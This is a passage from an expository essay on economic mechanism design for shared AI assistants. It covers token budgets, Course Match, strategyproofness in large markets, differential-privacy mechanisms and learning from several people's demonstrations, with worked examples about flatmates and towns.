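Kim and colleagues apply reusable credits to airports. Suppose an airline holds 10 of the 40 landing slots in an hour and a storm cuts the total to 20, leaving the airline entitled to 5. If it uses 7, it spends credits on the extra 2, and if it uses 3, it receives credits for the 2 it gives up. In simulations, the credit system reduced the total cost of delays and cancellations compared with a standard scheme of holding flights on the ground.

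But Kim and colleagues also prove that no such mechanism can always be efficient while also making honesty optimal, leaving every airline at least as well off as if it hadn't traded, and creating no new credits. New credits reduce what everyone else's savings can buy. This is a version of the limit on trade between Myerson's buyer and seller, which still applies when people trade with tokens.

### Markets with equal budgets

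An assistant can ask people what they want, set prices and buy on their behalf, instead of asking them to bid. Economists call this a pseudo-market, an idea that dates back to Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing bedrooms. Ann and Ben each value the large room at 10, the medium one at 2 and the small one at 0. Cara values them at 10, 8 and 0. Drawing lots would give Ann and Ben an average value of 4 each and Cara 6.

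In the pseudo-market, each person has 100 tokens to spend on chances of getting a room. The assistant sets prices so that demand matches the rooms available: 200 tokens for the large room, 100 for the medium one and nothing for the small one. Ann and Ben each buy half a chance of the large room and take the small one if they miss out, a combination worth 5 to each of them. Cara buys the medium room outright, which is worth 8 to her. All three do better than they would by drawing lots.

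People often need a bundle of items instead of a single item, and there may be no prices that exactly balance supply and demand for bundles. The economist Eric Budish showed in 2011 that prices can balance them approximately if budgets are nearly equal but no two are identical. Envy is also limited, because if Ann prefers Ben's bundle to her own, removing some single item from his bundle would end her envy.

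The Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has used a version of this mechanism to assign courses since 2013. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system. Students score each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for taking two particular courses together. A computer then searches for prices and gives each student the best schedule that fits her budget. For spring 2014, seven servers took 48 hours to do this and solved 4.5 billion optimization problems. Two further steps adjust prices and budgets so that no course exceeds its limit and few seats in popular courses stay empty.

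Course Match assigned 1,650 students to 285 courses in fall 2013 and 1,700 students to 344 courses in spring 2014. Empty seats in courses with a positive price made up 0.19 percent of the value of all seats in the fall and 0.07 percent in the spring. These figures measure waste at token prices, based on the preferences students reported, so they can't show whether the reports were accurate. Budish and Kessler tested the accuracy of reports in a laboratory experiment with students' real preferences. Students reported their preferences accurately enough for the mechanism to deliver benefits, but their mistakes did noticeable harm. The results helped persuade Wharton to adopt the system.

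Wharton's previous system also used tokens, but students bid them on each course separately. This gave students a reason to base their bids on what they expected others to do, and they were not very satisfied with the system. In Course Match, a student can gain from lying about her preferences only if she can shift the prices, which is hard for one student among 1,700. Surveys found large improvements in satisfaction and perceived fairness.

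Cai and colleagues note that Feeding America, a US network of food banks, auctions truckloads of donated food for an artificial currency called shares. A food bank with plenty of potatoes can save its shares for something it lacks, and the network doesn't have to guess who needs what. Bidding has worked well enough for the network to keep using it nationwide.

### Decisions that everyone shares

Tokens are harder to use when several people benefit from the same purchase. Suppose an office assistant orders a market report that all colleagues can read whenever their combined bids cover its cost. A colleague who knows that the others badly want the report can bid nothing and read it anyway.

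*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the assistant deny access to people who don't pay. The assistant can then use a truthful cost-sharing rule, such as splitting the cost equally among everyone willing to pay an equal share. This rule rejects some purchases that are worth more than they cost. If a report costs 1 token and is worth 0.99, 0.49 and 0.33 to three colleagues, no group of them will split the cost equally, so the assistant doesn't order it, although it is worth 1.81 in total.

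In the equilibrium that Onyeze and colleagues study, each person multiplies her values by a constant so that her tokens last to the end. They judge the result by whether any group could use its own share of the budget to get something that all its members prefer. How far the result can fall short of this standard depends on the waste in the cost-sharing rule, which can reach 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times a report's cost, or 0.83 times the cost for three people and 1.93 times for ten. The assistant doesn't need to know how people's values are distributed, and the values may be correlated. But the method must be able to exclude people from what is chosen, so it can't set the temperature of a shared room.

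### Tokens reveal priorities, not total need

A fixed budget shows which decisions a person cares about most, but not how much she cares overall. Cai and colleagues point out that with a single item, tokens don't show how much anyone wants it. If an assistant has one doctor's appointment to give away and tokens have no other use, the person with a cough and the person with chest pains will both bid everything.

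An ordeal, such as a long wait or a tedious form, can identify people with serious needs, because only they will put up with it. But the time they spend is lost. Cai and colleagues study both ordeals and a token mechanism, in which people divide their budgets among the items and win each with a probability proportional to the tokens they put on it. The researchers measure consumer surplus, the value people receive minus the burden of any ordeals. Either method alone may achieve only a negligible share of the best possible surplus, but the better of the two is guaranteed to achieve at least 1/3.80 of it, or about 26 percent, and close to a third if the values of separate items add up. The guarantee requires values to be independent across people and items, and the designer has to know their distributions to set the budgets.

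The linking mechanism depends on such knowledge even more directly. Suppose the assistant expects people to care strongly about half of all decisions, but Ann cares strongly about only one in ten. Over 100 decisions, she has to falsely claim a strong preference about 40 times, and she will often overrule Ben on things that barely matter to her. If the assistant tried to learn her true rate from her earlier reports, she would have a reason to exaggerate to get a larger ration.

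An honest person may also happen to care strongly about nearly everything this month and run out of strong claims. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest letting people reject the results afterwards and return to a default. People would have to reject all the results together, because otherwise they could lie and then cancel only the results they disliked.

### Needs that persist

Most of these guarantees assume that a person's needs today are independent of her needs tomorrow. That may be true of parking, but a flatmate who is ill and needs the heating up today will probably need it tomorrow too.

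*Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studies a single person whose need switches between high and low. Suppose an assistant can call in a human expert. The user always likes the expert's help, but it is worth the cost only when her need is high. The assistant can't check her need, so it can only reward her for doing without the expert today by promising more help later. If her need is low today and likely to stay low, that promise is worth little to her. Guo and Hörner prove that efficiency falls as needs become more persistent.

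The best mechanism gives her a budget of visits that she can claim without justifying them, and revises it after each choice. At first she gets the expert exactly when she should. But eventually the budget reaches one of its limits, and from then on she gets the expert either every time or never. A simple token rule does even worse. Guo and Hörner cite a numerical study of a related model in which counting every favor equally lost up to 30 percent of the possible surplus.

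### Hoarding, collusion and the size of the budget

Tokens work because people can save them, but saving also causes problems. A flatmate who spends two months abroad may come back with enough tokens to take the parking space every night for weeks. One who still has 40 tokens on the last evening will bid them all, even if she hardly needs the space. At Wharton, unused tokens expire each semester, partly because students would otherwise have a reason to misreport their preferences to save tokens for later. Onyeze and colleagues note the opposite danger when people share costs. If the others spend too fast, the best response may be to spend fast too, since nobody else will have tokens left to share the cost later.

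Collusion is less of a threat than under VCG payments. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the most a group can gain by coordinating its lies shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows. With three or more people, the mechanism has to check whether their reports look independent and replace suspicious ones with random reports. In the parking auction, two flatmates can save tokens by agreeing never to bid against each other, then use them to outbid the third, but they can only push her down to her guaranteed share.

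Someone also has to decide how large each budget should be, and the theorems take that decision as given. Wharton gives second-year students a base budget of 5,000 tokens and first-year students less. Within each group, the random differences that the mechanism needs are small, at most 80 tokens among 800 second-years. Equal budgets would give a flatmate with a chronic illness no more influence over the heating than anyone else. If she gets extra tokens because she says she is ill, others have a reason to say the same. The assistant can avoid this only by relying on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a doctor's note, or on an agreement the flatmates make before they know who will need the tokens most. The flatmates must also not trade tokens for cash, or the richest could buy everyone else's.

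## Does the temptation to misreport fade in a large group?

When three flatmates average their ideal temperatures, each can move the result by a third of a degree for every degree she exaggerates. In a town of 10,000 people, a resident can move it by only a ten-thousandth. The Wharton School relies on this effect in its course-assignment system. The system's manual, quoted in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017), tells students that thinking strategically won't help them, because each is only one of 1,600 and cannot influence the prices.

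Azevedo and Budish formalize this advice. They call a mechanism strategyproof in the large if the most a person can gain on average by misreporting shrinks to zero as the group grows, when everyone else's reported type is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. This must hold for every distribution that gives each type some chance of appearing.

Strategyproofness in the large is a weaker requirement than exact strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be best against every possible set of reports, in a group of any size. It is stronger than Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be best only for the one set of probabilities that everyone expects. Under Myerson's plan for the buyer and seller, for example, an eager seller gains by lying if buyers are eager more than half the time. A mechanism that is strategyproof in the large works for any such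 probabilities, so people don't have to guess them correctly.

The guarantee depends on the other participants' reports being random. Suppose a treasury sells 2,000 bonds to 1,000 dealers at a single price, the highest at which they want at least 2,000 bonds in total. If 999 dealers each bid for two bonds at 100 dollars, the last dealer can ask for one bond instead of two. Demand drops to 1,999, and the price drops from 100 dollars to zero. This can happen in an auction of any size, so the auction is not even approximately strategyproof. But the dealer would need to know the other bids almost exactly. If the other bids are a random mix, the chance that she can cause such a drop approaches zero as the auction grows.

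### Taking prices as given

A simple test for a large group is whether someone who has no influence on prices would still want to lie. In the single-price auction she would not, because she does best by asking for what she wants at the final price. In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay their own bids, so a dealer who values a bond at 110 dollars and expects any bid above 100 to win will bid 101, however many other dealers there are. Azevedo and Budish cite studies of government bond auctions that found considerable underbidding in pay-as-bid auctions but very little in single-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders.

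The same test works for mechanisms without prices. Suppose 300 families compete for 100 places at school A and 100 at school B. Each family names one school, and a school with too many applicants holds a lottery. Two hundred families value A at 10 and B at 2, and the other hundred value A at 10 and B at 8. If only the first group names A, each family in it has a 50% chance of a place, for an expected value of 5. A family in the second group only needs to know how popular the schools are to see that it does better by naming B, which it values at 8 and is certain to get, even though it prefers A.

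This is a simplified version of the Boston mechanism, which many school systems have used. In the full version, parents rank several schools. According to Azevedo and Budish, sophisticated parents put a relatively unpopular school high on their lists, while others waste their top places on schools they can't get into and sometimes get none of the schools they asked for. Course auctions in which students bid points on each course also fail the test, as does the course draft used at Harvard Business School. There is evidence that students misreport in both and that this lowers welfare. The mechanisms that pass include deferred acceptance, which is the basis for matching American medical graduates with hospitals, and pseudo-markets with equal budgets.

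Azevedo and Budish prove that the temptation to misreport fades in a large group if the mechanism treats people alike and nobody ever prefers another person's outcome to her own. Suppose Ann submits Ben's preferences instead of hers. She then gets what someone with Ben's preferences gets, which is no better for her if she doesn't envy him. She also slightly shifts the overall mix of reports, but this effect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n in a group of n people. For example, if 100 other people vote by tossing coins, one more vote decides the result about 8 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent if there are 10,000 others.

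Lotteries that break ties can cause envy, but a mechanism still passes if nobody envies a person with a worse lottery number. The bound on the gain from misreporting then shrinks only as about n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many people. Wharton's system passes this way because small random differences in students' budgets decide who gets the last seat in a popular course.

The theorem guarantees little unless the group has many more people than there are possible types, and a student's type in course assignment is her ranking of all possible schedules. With ten courses and schedules of four, there are 210 schedules and about 10^398 ways to rank them. In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore searched directly for lies that would help a student. They wrote a much faster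 algorithm for finding prices and ran it on real students' reports from three schools. A search program changed one student's scores for individual courses and kept any change that helped her.

The program found few or no profitable lies in two schools, but in the third it found a simple and effective one that the researchers had failed to predict in more than a year of work on the project. A student can understate how much she likes a course with spare seats and still be sure of getting it. She then seems to envy a classmate with a worse lottery number, and the algorithm has to prevent such envy when it adjusts budgets. Profitable lies became much harder to find when the algorithm ignored courses with spare seats in its check for envy. Both the flawed version and the repaired one are strategyproof in the large, so a mechanism with this property can still reward lying in a group of a few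 hundred students. The search may also have missed more complicated lies, and it treated the students' reports as their true preferences.

### Replacing a good equilibrium with honest answers

The school example has a good equilibrium, but families have to find it. A family in the second group that honestly names A can expect only about 5 instead of 8. Azevedo and Budish prove that a designer can usually get nearly the same results from honest reports. In the new mechanism, families report how much they value each school. The mechanism then counts the families of each kind, computes the equilibrium for such a population and names a school for each family. The families in the example still get 5 and 8. Ann, Ben and Cara got the same values when they bought chances of bedrooms with tokens, and Azevedo and Budish note that the new mechanism closely resembles that pseudo-market.

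The revelation principle uses a similar construction, but it requires the designer to know in advance how likely each type is, and honesty is best only if the others are honest too. This mechanism takes the probabilities from the reports. If other families lie, it treats their reports as true and chooses a good reply to them, so an honest family still has no reason to regret telling the truth.

The theorem requires outcomes to change smoothly with people's beliefs about one another. It also assumes people can say how strongly they prefer one school to another, which many find difficult. Families may distrust a system that chooses for them in a way they can't follow. Researchers disagree about how much welfare the Boston equilibrium gains over simpler methods such as deferred acceptance.

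### Adding noise to limit each person's influence

An assistant can also limit each person's influence by design. Differential privacy is a standard for computing results from people's data without revealing much about any one of them. A randomized procedure meets it with parameter ε if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε. McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that such a procedure also limits how much a person can gain by lying.

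Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. If a lie multiplies each outcome's probability by at most e^ε, it multiplies the liar's expected utility by at most the same factor, so she gains at most

e^ε − 1,

which is close to ε when ε is small. The bound is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. It holds whatever the others report, so the procedure is approximately strategyproof, which the bond auction is not.

McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism applies this to almost any goal. Suppose a town's assistant is choosing an evening for the library to stay open late. A thousand residents score each evening from 0 to 1, and the totals are 600 for Tuesday, 560 for Wednesday and 500 for Thursday. The assistant picks each evening with a probability proportional to e^(εT/2), where T is its total. With ε = 0.1, it picks Tuesday 88 percent of the time, Wednesday 12 percent and Thursday less than 1 percent. The expected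 total is about 595, so the randomness lowers expected welfare by less than 1 percent.

A resident can still gain by lying. If she values Wednesday at 1, Tuesday at 0.9 and Thursday at 0, claiming that Tuesday is worth nothing to her raises her expected utility from 0.9065 to 0.9068. A group can gain more, since k people who coordinate their lies can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(kε). *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) credits McSherry and Talwar with showing that differential privacy gives some protection against collusion, but with ε = 0.1 the bound is too loose to rule anything out once seven people work together.

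Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that if no report makes much difference, every report is nearly optimal. The resident loses almost nothing by scoring the evenings at random, so she has no particular reason to be honest. They also show that lying can be better than honesty whatever the others do. Suppose a club uses the exponential mechanism to choose the ticket price, in whole dollars, that brings in the most revenue. A member who would pay up to 5 dollars says she would pay only 4. This makes a price of 5 less likely and every other price more likely. She loses nothing, because a 5-dollar ticket is worth exactly 5 dollars to her, and she gains if the price is lower. If every member does this, the club's revenue falls.

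### Making honesty strictly better

Nissim and colleagues fix the mechanism by occasionally making people act on the preferences they reported. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programs, and each applicant then joins whichever funded program she prefers. Suppose an applicant values her first choice at 1, her second at 0.5 and her third at 0. If the government always funded the pair with the highest total reported value, she might rank her second choice last to help her first choice get funded.

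Instead, the government normally chooses the pair with the exponential mechanism, but occasionally it draws a pair at random and assigns each applicant to the program that she said she preferred. If it draws her second and third choices and she has swapped them, she gets her third. One pair in three has this effect, so she loses 1/6 on average by lying whenever the government draws at random. If it does so often enough for this loss to outweigh the small gain from lying the rest of the time, honesty is strictly better than any lie, whatever the others report.

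With the settings in Nissim and colleagues' proof, the government would draw at random 36 percent of the time with 1,000 applicants, 14 percent with 10,000 and less than 2 percent with a million. With n applicants, the average welfare loss is at most a constant times √(ln n / n). The method also works for choosing the locations of several facilities on a line. The average distance approaches the minimum as the group grows, whereas the Proportional mechanism for two facilities guarantees only that it is within a factor of 4 of the minimum, whatever the group's size.

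The repair requires people to make a choice of their own after the group decision, such as which program to join. Setting the temperature of a shared room leaves no such choice. The assistant could sometimes let a randomly drawn person decide, but lying would then hurt someone only if they were drawn, which happens with probability 1/n. To keep the gain from lying below that expected loss, the assistant would have to add so much noise to its decision that it would be little more likely to choose the best option than the worst.

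### Many small exaggerations

In shared decisions, tiny exaggerations can also add up. Suppose 1,000 residents decide what share of a budget goes to parks, and the town's assistant takes the mean of their answers. Of these residents, 700 want 0.6 and 300 want 0. If everyone is honest, the mean is 0.42, and no resident alone can move it by more than 0.001.

Still, each of the 700 can bring the mean slightly closer to 0.6 by reporting a higher number. If they all reported 1, the mean would be 0.7, which is more than they want. In equilibrium they report about 0.86 on average, and the mean is exactly 0.6. The 300 can't offset this, because they already report the lowest possible number. Each exaggeration moves the mean by less than 0.0003 on average, but together they move it by 0.18. With a million residents in the same proportions, each person's influence would be a thousand times smaller,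 but the mean would still be 0.6.

Whether this harms the town depends on how it measures welfare. The total distance from people's ideals falls from 252 to 180, because 0.6 is the median. But the total squared distance rises from 75.6 to 108, so the town is worse off by its own measure if it chose the mean to minimize squared distances.

The shift can be even larger. According to *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation*, when the average ideal in a large population is 0.5, the equilibrium result can be roughly 0.2 higher or lower. For example, if 71 percent of people want 0.71 and the rest want 0, honest reports average about 0.5, but strategic reports average 0.71.

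The mean rule is nevertheless strategyproof in the large. Azevedo and Budish note that so is any rule that treats people alike and gives everyone the same outcome, since nobody can envy anyone else's outcome. They consider the guarantee trivial for such rules and suggest a stricter version, which requires that, for some population, honesty remain clearly better than at least one lie however large the group grows. Voting rules fail this version because the effect of any single report shrinks to zero as the group grows.

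Azevedo and Budish argue that honesty is the best choice in a large enough group if working out a lie takes any effort. That is convincing for a complicated course market, but under the mean rule the best lie is easy to work out, since it is usually just the end of the scale. The students who exaggerated in the experiment by Louis and colleagues were in groups of five, so their behavior is weak evidence about a town of thousands.

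### Removing everyone's temptation at once

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, make a similar criticism of large-market guarantees in general. These guarantees limit what each person can gain by misreporting, but they don't ensure that honesty is exactly optimal for any fraction of the group. If even a small fraction misreports, the outcome may be far from what the theory predicts. Nguyen et al. propose a stronger standard, uniform strategyproofness, which requires that in a large enough group, the probability that nobody can gain by misreporting is close to 1.

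Their mechanism meets this standard for assigning bundles, such as course schedules, to people who spend tokens. It counts how many people report each type and rounds each count up to the next point on a grid with a random starting point. It then sets prices from the rounded counts. Unless a count is right next to a grid point, one person's lie doesn't change the rounded counts or the prices. She then does best to report honestly, because the mechanism uses her report to choose the best bundle her tokens can buy at those prices.

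Suppose there are 3,600 people and two types. The grid points are 120 apart, and a single report can matter only when a type's count is close to a grid point, which happens in at most 3 of 120 positions. With two types, the probability that anyone can shift the prices is at most 5 percent. For n people the bound is 3/√n, which reaches 100 percent in a group of nine and so gives no guarantee there.

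Rounding wastes some capacity because it inflates demand, which makes prices too high. With ten equally common types and 10,000 people, each type has about 1,000 members and the grid points are also 1,000 apart, so rounding could nearly double a count. With a million people, it would add at most about 10 percent. Real course assignment has far more types, and Nguyen and colleagues leave tests on real data to future work.

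The guarantee covers only people who each decide alone whether to lie. A large enough group acting together could still push a count past a grid point. Rounding a town's mean in the same way would not fix the mean rule, because a resident would usually gain nothing by exaggerating but would lose nothing either.

### Which groups are large enough?

The relevant group size is the number of people who take part in a given decision. An assistant with a hundred million users serves only three people when it sets the heating in their shared flat. A town or a university may have enough people for the temptation to misreport to fade, and so may a company that trains one model on ratings from many thousands of users. When people receive separate shares, a fairly small group can sometimes be enough, as the bond auctions with 13 bidders suggest. But even a million people may not be enough to keep reports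 truthful if everyone shares one outcome and it is set at the mean of those reports.

A household or a team is too small for any of these methods. Suppose three flatmates all score curry 1 and the other two dishes 0. With ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism orders curry only 37 percent of the time. Ordering it 95 percent of the time would require an ε of about 2.4, and the bound on the gain from lying would then be ten times the whole utility scale. Flatmates and colleagues also know one another's tastes, so they aren't facing a random population.

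## Does it help if people live with the consequences of what they demonstrate?

A flatmate loses nothing by telling the assistant "37 degrees". If the assistant learned only from how she sets the dial on evenings when she is home alone, she would have to give up some comfort to mislead it, however few people share the flat. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people earn a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions. They developed the idea in two papers, from July and December 2020.

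### Learning from several demonstrators

In apprenticeship learning, a robot watches someone do a task, infers a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain what it saw, and then acts to earn a high score. With several principals, each has a private reward function and gives one demonstration. The robot then tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards.

Each demonstration works like a ballot. If there are finitely many situations, actions and steps, there are finitely many possible demonstrations, and by Gibbard's theorem for mechanisms that use chance, no attractive mechanism gives every demonstrator a dominant strategy. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues add that this result holds only if people care little about the demonstration itself compared with what the robot does later.

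A common way of learning from demonstrations is easy to exploit. The method assumes that people plan well but not perfectly, and it picks the reward function that makes the whole set of demonstrations most likely. The behavior it predicts from that reward function has the same feature counts as the average demonstration. For a cleaning robot, these could be the minutes spent in each room. If Ann spends 30 minutes of an hour-long demonstration in the kitchen and Ben spends 40, the robot learns to spend about 35 there.

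Ben can get his 40 minutes by demonstrating 50. With N demonstrators, he should demonstrate N times the feature counts he wants, minus the sum of everyone else's. The third flatmate used the same formula to arrive at 37 degrees. But a demonstration has to be physically possible. If Ben wanted 50 minutes in the kitchen, the formula would require 70 minutes in an hour, so he would have to settle for demonstrating 60.

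Finding the closest possible demonstration is harder when a task has many steps. It requires finding how often the demonstrator should take each action in each situation at each step to minimize a squared distance, subject to linear equations set by the environment. But this is a least-squares problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. On a small grid, the solver found a misleading path very quickly.

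The solver targets the right feature counts, not directly the reward Ben would get from the robot's actual path, and the July paper calls the method heuristic. The solver may therefore miss the best lie, but it does show that profitable lies can be easy to find.

### Adding a cost of lying

In the December paper, a person with reward function R chooses the demonstration d that maximizes

βR(d) + the expected value of R for the robot's behavior.

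The first term is what she earns by demonstrating, and β is the weight of those earnings relative to what the robot does later. Gibbard's theorem covers the case β = 0.

Suppose the assistant records the temperature each flatmate sets when she is home alone, and uses the mean of those settings when all three are home. The third flatmate spends β evenings alone for every shared evening. For each degree she sets above the temperature she prefers, she loses β units of comfort on her evenings alone and gains at most 1/3 of a unit on the shared evening. If β is above 1/3, she does best to set the temperature she prefers, whatever the others do, so one evening alone for every two shared ones is enough.

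This works because even the first degree of exaggeration costs a full unit of discomfort. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, a small exaggeration costs almost nothing. When the others are honest, she then sets her dial

(4/3)/(β + 1/9)

degrees too high. That is 12 degrees if β = 0, 1.2 degrees if β = 1 and 0.13 degrees if β = 10. She never becomes completely honest, but her exaggeration soon becomes too small to matter.

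Fickinger and colleagues look for a value of β that makes honesty best whatever the robot does with the demonstrations. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A demonstration that is not one of Ann's best earns at least 1 less than the best, so she loses at least β by giving it. She can gain at most M by changing the robot's behavior, so no lie benefits her if β is above M. If rewards can be fractions, let γ be the smallest gap between the best reward and a lower one. Ann then loses at least βγ by lying, so honesty is best if β is above M/γ.

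This proof works if the demonstration and the robot's behavior each consist of a single action. But the December paper defines M as the most a person can earn in one step. Over T steps, the robot's behavior can be worth up to TM, so β > M is not enough.

Suppose three flatmates each clean for 60 minutes. The robot then spends 60 minutes cleaning the room they cleaned the longest, choosing at random if there is a tie. To Ann, a minute of cleaning is worth 3 in the kitchen, 2 in the bathroom and 0 in the hall, so M is 3. Ben spends his hour in the bathroom and Cara spends hers in the hall. If Ann spends hers in the kitchen, the three rooms tie, and the robot's hour is worth (180 + 120 + 0)/3 = 100 to her on average. If she moves a single minute to the bathroom, the robot cleans the bathroom, which is worth 120 to her. With β = 4, she loses 4 and gains 20 from this lie, so lying benefits her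 even though β is larger than M.

Replacing M with TM fixes the proof, so any β above 180 would be safe here. With fractional rewards, γ must also become the smallest gap between whole demonstrations. That gap can be much smaller than the gap between single actions, because a loss at one step can almost cancel a gain at another.

In the December paper's grid simulation, the strategic human became honest once β exceeded about 100, and social welfare then rose significantly. The simulation does not test the theoretical bounds, because its solver weighed β against a squared distance between feature counts rather than against the reward from the robot's path.

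In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. That is plausible, but people also hide harmless opinions at work. Consequences encourage honesty only if the action that is best for a person also shows what she wants from the robot.

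### Voting by demonstrating

Three flatmates choose among three dishes. Each picks one, the dish with the most picks wins, and the assistant breaks ties by drawing lots. Ann's utilities for the dishes, from best to worst, are u₁, u₂ and u₃, which add up to 1.

Her pick matters only if the other two pick different dishes. If one of them picks her favorite, she can make it win by picking it too. If they pick her second and third choices, an honest pick creates a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Picking her second choice instead makes it win, which is worth u₂ to her. So lying can help her if u₂ is above 1/3.

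If all possible utilities are drawn as points in a triangle, lying can help in 1/3 of its area. These are the points where two of the three dishes are both worth more than 1/3. For each pair of dishes, those points form a smaller triangle with sides a third as long, so it has 1/9 of the area, and there are three pairs.

Now suppose each flatmate has to eat the dish she picks once before the shared dinner, so β = 1. In the case where the others pick her second and third choices, honesty gives Ann u₁ + 1/3 and lying gives her 2u₂. Lying pays only if

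2u₂ − u₁ > 1/3.

With utilities listed from best to worst, people previously gained by lying if their utilities fell in a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (2/3, 1/3, 0). The last corner is now (5/9, 4/9, 0), which is a third as far from the opposite side, so the triangle's area falls from 1/3 of all possible utilities to 1/9.

The December paper gives the same two figures. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues instead report that for 1/9 of utilities, people can gain by lying when they announce their choices but not when they demonstrate them. By the calculation above, that share is 2/9, and 1/9 is the share for which people can still gain by lying when they demonstrate.

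For any β, the same geometry gives a share of

1/(3(1 + 2β)).

With β = 10, the share is 1.6 percent. It never reaches zero, because someone may like two dishes almost equally. These figures are shares of possible tastes and don't predict how often people lie. Ann also has to expect the other two to pick her second and third choices.

The July paper studies repeated demonstrations too. Each person has T turns to operate the robot and choose an option. The robot sees the choices but not how much people enjoy them, and afterwards it makes one choice itself. Suppose Ann's favorite is worth R to her and every other option is worth at least Δ less. If she picks her favorite in less than a fraction q of her turns, she gives up more than (1 − q)TΔ. The robot's choice is worth at most R to her, so she would do better to be honest if

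T > R/((1 − q)Δ).

Suppose the robot treats the dish each person chose most often as her vote. To change her vote, Ann has to pick other dishes in at least half her turns, so q is 1/2. If she values the dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, more than 6 turns are enough to keep her honest. If she values them at 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, it takes more than 100 turns. The argument also requires that the others don't react to her choices on their own turns. Otherwise, she might pick a dish to influence them.

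### When the assistant does most of the work

The main weakness of collegial mechanisms is that β falls as the assistant contributes more. If Ann picks one dinner for herself and the assistant then relies on that pick for 100 shared dinners, β is 0.01. Lying can then benefit her for 32.7 percent of possible utilities, almost as many as when her pick has no consequences. People usually want an assistant to do far more than they do themselves, which is when they have the least reason to demonstrate honestly.

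The general bound is even more restrictive. For β to exceed M/γ, a person's smallest possible sacrifice must outweigh the most the robot could ever do for her. That may be true if the robot only occasionally helps with a job people mostly do themselves, but it is unlikely if the robot takes over the job.

A rule that limits each person's influence needs a much smaller β. When the assistant takes the mean of n people's dial settings and discomfort grows evenly with distance, any β above 1/n is enough. The assistant can also let people act for themselves more often, so that each demonstration affects fewer of its later decisions. But then Ann gets less help, because she has to choose more of her dinners herself.

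People who share an assistant may also have different values of β. If two flatmates are often home alone and the third rarely is, the first two have good reason to set the dial honestly, while the third can exaggerate and pull the mean toward 25. Someone who depends on the robot because she can't do much of the task herself can also exaggerate.

### Honest demonstrations can miss the best compromise

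Suppose Ann values curry, salad and pizza at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Salad is the best joint choice, with a total of 0.8 compared with 0.6 for either of the others. But if both are honest, Ann demonstrates curry and Ben demonstrates pizza. They would demonstrate the same dishes if Ann liked only curry and Ben liked only pizza, so the robot can't determine from their demonstrations whether salad is the best joint choice or worth nothing to either of them.

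The July paper proves that this problem does not arise with one person who always picks her favorite, because the robot can copy her. With several people, the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of times the robot acts. If it serves curry every evening, Ann and Ben lose 0.2 per evening.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that gets people to reveal their whole ranking. It runs for M rounds, where M is now the number of actions, and in each round every person picks an action. If she has not picked it before, the robot carries it out, she receives the reward, and the action scores 1/t points in round t. If she repeats an earlier pick, nothing happens.

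After each round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and chooses an action completely at random. It has a 50 percent chance of getting through all M rounds without stopping. If it does, it draws an action with probability proportional to the action's score.

Ann gets a reward from each action only once, so she gains nothing by picking curry again. She prefers earlier rewards, and the robot may stop after any round, so she picks the actions in her true order of preference. This order also gives her favorites the highest scores in the final draw.

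This algorithm's distortion grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M). To see why, suppose there are n people whose utilities each add up to 1, and let W be the total utility of the best action. A random choice gives an average total utility of n/M. An action that someone ranks in place t is worth at most 1/t to her, because t − 1 others are worth at least as much. The best action's score is therefore at least W. All the scores add up to nH, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, so the score-based draw picks the best action with probability at least W/(nH). Its expected total utility is therefore at least W²/(nH).

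Each kind of draw happens half the time. The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so expected welfare is at least

W/√(MH),

and H grows like log M. The algorithm thus guarantees about 43 percent of the best possible welfare with 3 actions, but only about 4 percent with 100.

For Ann and Ben, the score-based draw chooses salad only 30 percent of the time. It favors curry and pizza, which are each first on one list, over salad, which is second on both. Ann and Ben's average total is 0.66, slightly less than if the robot had picked a dish completely at random.

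The algorithm as written also lets Ann gain by picking curry again in the third round instead of pizza. Pizza is worth nothing to her, so she gives up no reward by skipping it, and it gets no points from her. In the score-based draw, this raises the probability of curry from 4/11 to 4/10 and of salad from 3/11 to 3/10. The robot could prevent this by requiring a new action in every round.

Once the robot requires complete rankings, it no longer needs consequences to keep them honest. Its final lottery is a voting rule called the harmonic rule. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) describes this rule as strategyproof when people report rankings. If Ann swapped two dishes in her ranking, she would only give the higher score to the one she likes less. For utilities that add up to 1, no strategyproof rule has a distortion that grows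 more slowly than the harmonic rule's, but rules that give people a reason to lie can reduce distortion to about √M.

These results describe growth as the number of options increases, but most households choose among only a few. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculated exact worst cases for rules in this family with up to five options and found them significantly better than the general bounds.

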